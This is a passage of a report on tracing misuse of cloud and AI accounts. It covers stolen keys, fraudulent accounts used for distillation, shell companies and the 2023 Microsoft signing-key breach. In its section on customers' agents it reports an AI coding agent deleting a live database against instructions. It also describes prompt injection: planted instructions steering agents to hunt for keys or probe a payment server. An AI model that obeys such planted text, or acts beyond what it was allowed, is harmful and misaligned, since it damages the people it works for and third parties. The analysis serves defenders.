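Microsoft's customer files were of little help because the stolen keys led only to the accounts of the companies they were stolen from. Better identity checks on those companies would only have given Microsoft more accurate information about the victims.

Microsoft found the useful evidence well beyond its own logs, which fits Rid and Buchanan's point about aperture. Its annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) mentions public sources, informants and content provenance tools. The provenance tools read a label that Microsoft attaches to pictures made with its AI, and this connected many of the images to its service even though the group's software could remove the label. Seizing the website produced more evidence.

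Customer records at another company may still have helped trace the group. Its relay saved images to a computer at an AWS address in Virginia, and its websites used registered domain names. Whoever arranged those services presumably gave a name or a means of payment. Microsoft has not disclosed whether such records helped. If they did, that would be a modest argument for identity checks at firms that rent out servers and domain names, since thieves need those as well as stolen keys.

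The process was also slow and expensive. Seven months passed between the first revoked key and the four names, and Microsoft has a Digital Crimes Unit with its own lawyers and investigators. A web design firm that finds 40,000 strange requests on its bill couldn't run that kind of investigation.

#### The outcome since

In March 2025 Microsoft sent criminal referrals to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list that runs to June 2026, records no arrest or judgment in the case. It does record arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned an arrest or judgment here. The claims against the four are still allegations, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce in Iran.

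Microsoft says it cut off the group's use of the stolen keys around September 2024 by cancelling and replacing the customers' credentials. It could do this long before anyone had identified the thieves because it needed to know only which accounts were affected. But it also alleges that the fraud continued in some form until at least January 2025, so cancelling the keys did not stop the thieves.

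### How common stolen access is

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It shows how intruders got into customers' Google Cloud systems during 2025, based on a subset of the activity Google observed.

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfigured settings | 29.4% | 21% |
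| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Flaws in other companies' software that the customer ran | 2.9% | 44.5% |

Google Cloud thinks its own stronger protections may have pushed intruders towards software flaws. That is possible, but Google gives only shares, not the total number of intrusions. If new software attacks raised that total by 73%, the share for credentials would fall from 47.1% to 27.2% even if the number of credential intrusions stayed the same. A weak or absent password is also a different problem from a stolen key, which may be strong.

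The same report includes separate figures from Mandiant, Google's security company. In the second half of 2025, intruders got in through an identity problem in 83% of the cases Mandiant handled on major clouds and online software services. This broad category includes persuading a help desk to reset an employee's password. Stolen credentials, narrowly defined, accounted for 21% of cases, abuse of a trusted outside company's access for another 21%, and deception by telephone for 17%.

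These intruders targeted data in 73% of cases. In 5%, they took over cloud services to support attacks on other people. In these cases, account records are most likely to lead investigators to blame the victim of the theft for harm to a third party. Such cases are a small share of account thefts, but possibly a large share of the misuse that investigators trace to an account.

Attempts to steal accounts are far more common than successful thefts. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, Microsoft counted 32% more attacks on identities in the first half of 2025, and more than 97% of them were attempts to guess passwords. Accounts used by software tend to have weaker protection than those used by people. Microsoft (2026) lists the theft of "AI serving capacity" among the ways attackers now exploit AI.

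Automation has also made theft faster. In September 2026, Google described a theft of credentials by AI agents that took less than six hours (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). The attacker stole thousands of credentials and sent the traffic through a cloud environment they had already broken into (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*). A victim who traced the traffic would first have reached the owner of that environment, who was also a victim.

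There is much less evidence about what victims pay. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 ran down its customers' account balances, but gives no amounts. The complaint's figure of $5,000 is only the minimum loss the law requires for a claim. The best-known estimate is from Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, which calculated in 2024 that stolen access to hosted models could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig assumed the thief would use as much as the account allowed, so this is a worst case and a poor guide to the usual bill.

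### When the customer's own agent does it

Misuse by a customer's own AI agent can be harder to spot than misuse by a thief, because the agent can do harm while using the customer's key, from the customer's usual address, during office hours.

This can happen when a stranger hijacks the agent, often by planting instructions in something it reads. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into an "unauthorized conduit" for exploring a company's network. In August 2025, intruders inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and the code directed developers' own AI assistants, already installed on their computers, to look for passwords and keys.

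An agent can also do damage without an intruder. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything.

Suppose the web design firm asks an agent to update a client's website. A visitor has left a comment containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and starts probing the client's payment server. The visitor is the obvious culprit, but he may be impossible to find. The firm has probably committed no crime, because the main American law against computer intrusion generally requires intent. The firm might still have to pay damages if it gave the agent access to a payment server for a job that only involved changing text.

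If there was no hidden instruction, the firm is the most natural party to hold responsible, because it chose the agent and set it to work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was a small claim about bad advice, and courts may divide the blame differently when an agent damages a stranger's property and its developer had advertised it as safe to run unsupervised.

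#### Logs that identify the agent

Many agents use an employee's credential, so the log cannot show whether the employee or the agent sent a request. Giving each agent its own identity would fix this. Microsoft already treats agents as identities that a company's access controls must cover. A good log would record which agent acted, who started it, what instruction it received, what it read and which tools it used.

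In the example, such a log would show that the employee did not type the commands and that the probing began just after the agent read the comment. It would also preserve the comment as evidence. The firm could shut down that one agent and keep the rest of its business running.

Investigators could not tell from the log who wrote the comment, so they would have to start again with the records of the client's website. They also could not tell whether a vague instruction such as "fix whatever is broken" gave permission to touch the payment server. And if someone stole the agent's own credential, the log would wrongly identify the agent, as it now wrongly identifies the customer.

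The full log may be split between companies. The operator of the model sees the questions and answers, while the firm's own systems record which pages the agent opened. On Azure's OpenAI service, Microsoft keeps questions and answers for up to 30 days, but keeps none for customers who are allowed to switch off abuse monitoring and have done so. A firm that wants to defend itself six months later needs its own copy, and would have to protect it because, as Microsoft notes, logs of AI use can expose sensitive data.

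### What the remedies can do

Short-lived credentials are the most promising remedy. Software requests a new credential every hour or so, and the old one stops working, so a thief who finds one in public code a year later can't use it. In one case in Google Cloud's report, an intruder broke in during late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, whereas hourly credentials would have expired long before the break-in.

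Microsoft advises customers to use its identity service for serious work, or to replace their keys regularly. But the ordinary key is still the default, and the customers who most need protection are the least likely to change it. Making short-lived credentials standard would probably prevent more false accusations than adding another identity check at sign-up, though customers would have to do some work on older software.

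Short-lived credentials fail when the intruder controls the system that requests them. Google Cloud describes intruders who started on a developer's computer and had full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours. They abused the trust between the cloud and an outside service for building software, so the cloud issued them valid credentials. Stealing the provider's own keys would be even worse, because the intruder could then make his own credentials.

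Anomaly alerts flag changes in how someone uses an account. Some systems give every login a risk score based on the device, place and time, and Google Cloud recommends alerts for sudden jumps in requests or in data leaving the account. These alerts suit intrusions that involve no conventional malware for a virus scanner to catch, such as the one described in GRC Outlook's *Microsoft Warns How One Stolen Login Triggered a Massive Cloud Breach* (2026). Detection could still improve, since only 52% of organisations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were the first to detect the intrusion themselves.

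An alert for unusual activity works well when an accountancy firm that normally sends 200 questions a day sends 40,000 overnight. It works badly for a start-up whose app has just become popular, because new customers and thieves can both cause a sudden rise in usage. A hijacked agent logs in from its usual place at its usual time, so the alert has to depend on what the agent does. Filters for forbidden content also miss thieves who request only permitted content. Microsoft identified three of the alleged Storm-2139 users later than the others, and those three did not appear to have made any forbidden images.

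Detecting a theft early also helps with attribution. If a customer notices a theft after six weeks, a provider that deletes questions after 30 days can no longer show what the thief asked for at the start. An early alert lets the provider preserve the complete log, even if nobody yet knows who was responsible.

Spending caps limit the damage most directly. Suppose the design firm normally spends $300 a month, and a thief uses $2,000 worth of computing a day for 12 days before anyone notices. The firm owes $24,000. A cap of $1,000 a month would cut the thief off within half a day. This works only if the cap stops service, and in many cloud systems a "budget" only sends a warning email. A hospital that uses a hosted model to sort urgent messages might reasonably prefer a large bill to a sudden shutdown, so it needs a higher limit and someone on call.

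Caps do little against misuse that costs almost nothing, such as writing a few hundred fraudulent emails. A group that has stolen many keys can also evade them more easily. A thief who spent $20 a day on each of fifty keys would get $1,000 of computing a day, and customers like the design firm would all stay under their caps.

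## False names, resellers and shell companies

A group that wants many accounts can get them without theft by opening accounts under false names, buying access from a reseller, or putting a shell company between itself and the provider. The provider issues a genuine account to the applicant, but the name on it does not reveal who benefits. Identity checks should help more here than against stolen keys, because the deception usually happens at sign-up.

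### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. In this technique, called distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. Distillation is legal in itself, and AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But Anthropic does not let customers train competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

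Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply).

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
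| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic used metadata, the details that accompany a request, such as when it arrived, but does not specify which details. It also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic named all three companies with "high confidence".

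Apart from the payment methods, this evidence came from how people used the accounts, so Anthropic could name a customer even though the sign-up details were false.

Across the three accusations, MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. A few researchers with an automated script could produce the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, so Anthropic's phrase "industrial-scale" suits MiniMax much better than DeepSeek.

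According to Anthropic, the companies gained access through resellers that run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer can easily exceed, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognises these campaigns by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

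### What outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available", but the post only describes the evidence. Outsiders do not have the network addresses, account list or metadata, and they cannot tell whether a researcher acted on a company's orders or somebody else imitated that researcher. The logs also cannot prove that a company trained a model on the answers it collected.

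Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Both facts make independent confirmation more valuable, though neither is a reason to dismiss the accusation.

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and that Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models. The companies have separate logs, so their similar findings give the allegations some support, although the companies also compete with DeepSeek.

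On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it in detail. The agencies can use intelligence sources that no company has, so their agreement with Anthropic ought to carry weight. But they rely in places on what companies had already disclosed. For example, MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours appears in both the advisory and Anthropic's February post. It is unclear how much the agencies discovered themselves.

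They also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence that the government directed them. Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, and only direction would make the Chinese state responsible for the campaigns.

Outsiders can at least check the dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and listed Claude 3.7 and several later Claude models among the campaign's targets. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so those Claude models can only have helped with later versions.

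The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington denied earlier claims, according to TechRadar, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that China criticized the advisory the next day. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

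Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which are the best evidence that anyone can inspect. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. These papers confirm that Chinese developers openly train on American models' answers, but they don't show who opened the accounts or under what names.

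### The reseller's other customers

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that American descriptions of the resellers focus too much on a few laboratories. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China use the same resellers, known there as "transfer stations", and pay as little as a tenth of the official price. One fraudulent account may therefore carry requests from both an AI company and a student, and Anthropic sees the reseller's network address for both.

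A company might obtain Claude's answers without using an account, by buying them from a reseller. The reseller handles every question and reply, so it can keep copies, and Chinese developers say that some resellers sell these as training data. Qian could not verify how common this is. If a company trained on such data, the reseller would have opened the accounts and its customers would have asked the questions. An investigator who found Claude's style in the company's model therefore could not conclude that the company had run a network of false accounts.

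Seizing the reseller's records might not show which model a customer used either, because some resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. A customer whose records show payment for Claude may have received answers from another model. Qian reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 of these services and found that many made such substitutions. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real service.

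In September 2025 Anthropic barred any business more than 50% owned by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever the business operates. In April 2026 it also began asking some users for a photo identity document and a live selfie. According to Qian, suppliers to the resellers responded with forged documents and, where those failed, recruited people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. Better forgery detection does not catch these recruits, because their documents are real and their faces match them. The provider then correctly identifies someone who may know nothing about the misuse.

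Still, the checks cost the resellers money. Qian mentions that iris scans harvested for a different identity scheme sold for under $30 each. If borrowed identities cost $30 each, 24,000 of them would cost $720,000. A large AI company could afford that, but a reseller that opens accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit would lose $25 on each one. Stricter checks would therefore probably remove much of the cheap resale to students and hobbyists before they stopped a well-funded laboratory.

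### An open rental in Jakarta

Some customers do not need a false name to rent restricted chips. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China, to a data centre in Indonesia that was renting them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. According to PC Gamer's summary, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison.

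Tom's Hardware reports that INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care, and that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. Stricter identity checks would not have prevented the deal, because Indosat already knew its customer was from Shanghai and no rule required it to refuse such a customer. A similar deal would now probably need a licence under the November 2026 rule, since 2,300 chips at the B200's official rating total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

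Tom's Hardware adds that some people worry about blacklisted companies using the same route. Ownership checks would matter more if they did, because such a company would have a reason to rent through an innocent-looking start-up.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers, is accused of some conduct that was lawful at the time and some that was not. According to Cherney, The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Renting chips this way was generally as lawful as INF Tech's arrangement, but moving restricted chips into China without a licence would have been illegal. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Tom Cotton alleged "diversion" of chips to China through a network of shell companies and subsidiaries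 (Cotton, 2025).

Nobody has proved that allegation in public. Singapore's police confirmed in 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, and the company was still under suspicion in November 2026.

Nvidia had checked Megaspeed and concluded, according to Tom's Hardware, that it was legally qualified, belonged to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia also found no sign of diversion. Former American officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have barred the sales. Cotton describes the company as a spin-off of a business owned by the Chinese government. Nvidia and its critics may both have their facts right, because a share register lists a company's present owners but not its old business ties or who will use the chips.

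Counting chips may reveal more. According to a later report in Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. In an invented example, a company imports 10,000 chips that each need about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Running them all takes 14 megawatts. If the company's only data centre has a 5-megawatt supply, it can run about 3,600 chips, and an inspector should ask where the other 6,400 are. They may be stored in a warehouse until a new building is ready, so the gap justifies a visit but does not prove smuggling.

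No single company has all the figures for this comparison. The chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, the data centre's landlord or electricity supplier knows how much power is available, and customs officers know what crossed the border. If chips did go to China, pooling these records would have been a better way to find out than examining Megaspeed's shareholders again.

### A training company without students

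Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers without paying for it. He used it to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins, and the coins were worth nearly $1 million. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the court left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

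Prosecutors did not name the providers. DCD, a trade publication, inferred from the prosecutors' descriptions that the providers were probably Amazon Web Services, which would have lost $2.5 million, and Microsoft, which would have lost more than $969,000.

Parks registered some accounts with email addresses from MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, two corporate entities he operated. CP3O was also his nickname. But he lied about his business, telling one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, when he had no such company and no students. A check that looked only for a registered company and a real director might well have approved him.

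But checking the customer's identity would have stopped most of what followed. Prosecutors allege, according to The Record, that Parks opened five accounts at one provider under various names and email addresses, and that he twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending an old one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". If the provider had required a passport each time and compared it with its own list of suspended customers, Parks would have needed a forged document or an accomplice to continue. The provider could have done this without information from a competitor, although a warning might have helped the other provider.

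Ordinary credit control might have worked even better. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) describes how the man persuaded the providers to defer his bills and raise his limits, and deflected their questions about unpaid balances. He used about $3.60 of computing for every dollar of coins he mined, so the scheme would have lost money if he had paid in advance. The providers could also have checked whether his machines' internet traffic fit his story. Ten thousand students watching lessons would produce a lot of traffic, but mining produces very little even when the machines are busy.

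The law did reach the right man, but slowly. His indictment came in April 2024, 32 months after the scheme ended.

### How easy it is to buy an anonymous company

A more careful fraudster than Parks would use a company that nobody could trace to him. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard it is to get one. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and valued confidentiality, they asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would have to supply. International rules require countries to ensure that the authorities can find a company's real owner. The researchers argue that, in practice, the authorities can do this only if the firm that sets up the company collects proof of identity.

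Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Because many firms never replied, a customer would have had to email about 12 of them, on average, before one offered an untraceable company.

In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms asked for notarised identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

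The researchers also varied the emails at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect what the customer had written. These are some of the results from the international sample, as shares of all emails sent:

| What the email contained | No reply | Asked for certified identity documents | Asked for no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant from a low-risk country such as Norway | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
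| A consultant on government contracts from a country with a reputation for corruption | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| A consultant to Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, from a country associated with terrorism | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| A reminder of the penalties for breaking the rules | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Reminding firms of the penalties did not make them ask for better documents. Offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents, though the share asking for no documents at all was also lower than with the ordinary email. Firms replied less often to customers who looked risky, but those that replied took little extra care. This is discouraging for KYC schemes that rely on companies to sort customers into risk tiers.

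The experiment recorded only offers to sell, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Many of the firms were also small and unregulated, and a large cloud provider has more to lose from a scandal. But a cloud provider relies on these firms' identity checks when it checks a corporate customer. If the holding company behind Pelican Proteins came from a firm that never asked for the buyer's identity, the provider could inspect every certificate and find them all genuine. One such firm told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given", so a later subpoena to the firm would not identify the buyer either.

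The emails date from 2010 and 2011, and governments have since tightened the rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021. The share of emails that produced an offer without any documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the researchers are cautious about whether compliance got worse, but they found no improvement.

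Several governments have created public registers where companies must declare their beneficial owners, but companies do not have to prove that the declarations are true. The British register, for example, has included a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". If a cloud provider checks a customer's declaration against such a register, the two may match only because the customer made the same unverified claim in both.

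The results were much better in several countries that regulate incorporation firms, where nearly all of the firms asked for identity documents. A provider could therefore reasonably place more trust in companies from those countries, and ask companies from elsewhere to prove directly who their owners are. That would have little effect on a reseller's network of personal accounts, because such a network doesn't need a company.

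### Sharing data between providers

Resellers' networks are the clearest case for sharing data, because each provider sees only its own part. Suppose a reseller opens 1,000 accounts at each of three providers, uses a different name for every account, and pays for all 3,000 with the same 50 cards. Each card then pays for 20 accounts at each provider, so if the providers investigate only cards that pay for more than 30, none of them will investigate these. If they combined their data, they would find 50 cards that each pay for 60 accounts.

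Comparing customers' names would find nothing here because the names all differ. Providers would need to compare payment cards, network addresses and repeated wording in prompts. They could do this with the private set intersection that Heim and Egan suggested for customer lists. This would help less against a company that splits up a large training run, because providers would need to add up the chip-hours under one beneficial owner.

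Companies already share some information about misuse. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and reports from other companies helped it name the three laboratories. The September advisory called for much more sharing among model companies, cloud providers and the services that offer many models through one connection. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who should organise it or what legal protection the participants would have. Because these companies compete with each other, their lawyers will want both questions settled before the companies share customers' payment details.

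Uren doubts that sharing will achieve much, because the resale market is profitable and its suppliers can adjust. He thinks action against particular companies is more promising, though he doubts that the US government will take it. In June 2026 the government held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China, an obstacle that better attribution would not have removed.

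Sharing between providers also spreads mistakes. A university that puts 200 students behind one network address and one purchasing card looks much like a small reseller. If one provider closes the university's accounts and the others copy the decision, the students lose every service at once. Providers would do better to share the facts that raised suspicion and investigate separately, because one of them may know that the customer is a university.

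The agencies' advice makes such mistakes harder to correct. MeriTalk reports that the agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld adds that the companies are not supposed to tell the account holder, since a real distiller would move to another account. It also notes that it can be hard to tell a distiller from a heavy business user or a team testing models. An innocent customer mistaken for a distiller would receive worse answers and have no decision to appeal.

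## When the provider itself is attacked

An intruder inside the provider's own systems can make its logs unreliable. When a thief uses a stolen key or a reseller uses false accounts, the logs stay intact, so the provider can still show which account did what, even if the name on the account is wrong.

The most important of these systems form the control plane, the management layer that issues identities, assigns machines to customers and keeps the logs. An intruder who controls it can appear to be any customer, or run a job that belongs to no customer. The intruder may also be able to delete the record of the intrusion or replace it with a false one. Identity checks and monitoring both depend on the control plane being secure.

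### What happens to the four links

In the invented case of the web design firm, an investigator links the malicious script to a workload by finding the matching exchange with the hosted model in the provider's logs. An intruder who deletes the record of that exchange prevents the match, and one who adds a false entry may lead the investigator to an exchange that never took place. A forbidden training run is harder to hide because the power company's meter, which the provider doesn't control, still records the electricity it uses.

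An attack on the provider does the most damage to the link from the workload to the account, which had the best figure in the example, 0.99. A provider recognises customers by checking credentials it issued, so an attacker who can issue credentials passes every check. The design firm gets the bill, and it can't clear itself by showing that a key was stolen from its systems, because none was.

The firm's KYC file is still accurate, but the firm had nothing to do with the request. An intruder who copies the file also gets passport scans and company papers, and can use them to open accounts elsewhere in real people's names. To find who was responsible, investigators have to start again from the break-in at the provider, which is a separate crime with its own evidence.

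One intrusion can also spoil many cases at once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider's logs support 400 investigations a year, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong because of an ordinary key theft. About four would go wrong in a typical year. If there were instead a 1% chance each year that an intruder had corrupted the logs, the long-run average would still be four a year, but nothing would be wrong in 99 years out of 100, and all 400 cases would be in doubt in the remaining year. A provider's good record in ordinary cases therefore gives little reassurance about the risk of corrupted logs.

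The intruder can cause this doubt without framing anyone. Once people know he could have forged any customer's identity, every account holder accused of misuse in that period has a plausible defence that a prosecutor would have to rule out.

In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. He issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Investigators could not rely on DigiNotar's logs because the intruder had been able to tamper with them. Browser makers stopped trusting any of the company's certificates, including the valid ones, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

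### The stolen signing key

The best-documented attack on a large cloud provider's identity system involved email, not AI, but the same weakness could have exposed other services. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes it in full. The Board, a US government body with members from agencies and companies, investigated major cyber incidents.

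When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the service accepts for a limited time. The identity system signs each token with a secret signing key, and the email service checks the signature. Whoever holds the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys because the manual process had caused a major outage. It also had no system to warn staff when a key was getting old. A separate flaw made business email accept login tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, these gave the group access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

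The group used this access selectively. In May and June 2023 it entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included four foreign government bodies, three think tanks, the US ambassador to China, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department writes the export controls on AI chips. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

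#### A customer noticed first

The State Department detected the attack, which Microsoft had missed, because it had bought a premium licence that included a log of every time a program opened a mailbox. Its security staff had written their own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", which used the log to flag programs that behaved unusually. The alert went off in mid-June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

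Few if any other victims had paid for that log. Microsoft switched it on for them after the intrusion, but could not recover earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and later found that they had had access since 6 June.

For the first ten days, the evidence seemed to point to carelessness by the customers, and Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or compromised a customer's device, as in most cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same assumption and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that the intruders' tokens had been signed with its own key, although its identity system had never issued them.

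Once Microsoft had revoked the old key, no genuine token carried its signature, so any token that did came from the intruders. This helped Microsoft identify which accounts they had entered. If they had stolen a key in everyday use, their tokens would have been mixed in with those of ordinary customers.

Some victims doubted that the warnings were real. Congressman Don Bacon thought a Microsoft message telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the message, and the FBI told him about the intrusion a month later.

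#### How the group got the key

Nobody outside the group is known to have learned how it got the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the group had reached the file through an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021. By November Microsoft had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no such file containing the key. It did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

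The gap affects any attribution that depends on these logs. Microsoft normally kept them for 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before 15 May, the start date it first published. If the group took the key in 2021, it had about two years to use it, and the logs that might have shown whether it did no longer exist.

### How investigators still named a state

Microsoft identified the group, Storm-0558, before it understood the break-in, because it recognised some of the group's servers. Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden networks, and Microsoft believes an earlier disruption had forced the group onto equipment that was easier to recognise.

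The intruders had fooled the email provider's identity system, but they had also rented a server from an American hosting company. After receiving a legal demand, that company gave the government a copy of the server's disk on 21 June. The disk contained evidence of what the intruders had done and tried to do.

Investigators also considered the group's history and targets. Security researchers had followed Storm-0558 for more than 20 years, and Google linked at least one entity associated with the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The group had previously targeted diplomats and people connected with Taiwan and the Uyghurs. This time it read the email of officials who were preparing the US Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged this campaign consistent with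 the work of a state group.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government, which has denied involvement. The conclusion is credible because several organisations with different evidence supported it, although affiliation does not establish who ordered the attack. As in the Mandiant case of 2013, investigators named a state without publicly naming the individual attackers. They could do this because the group had two decades of recognisable habits. A new criminal gang that stole the same key would have no such history for investigators to compare.

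### What Microsoft has changed

By early July 2023, Microsoft had revoked the key, fixed the flaw that allowed the key to open business mailboxes, and replaced its other signing keys. It also gave more customers detailed logs at no extra charge. In November 2023 it announced a broader security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In September 2024 it reported that it now kept its signing keys in protected hardware and replaced them automatically.

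In April 2024, Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its basic security (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The changes deal well with how the group used the key, but they offer less assurance about how the group got it. Microsoft never found out how that happened, so it can't be sure the same route is now closed.

### Midnight Blizzard

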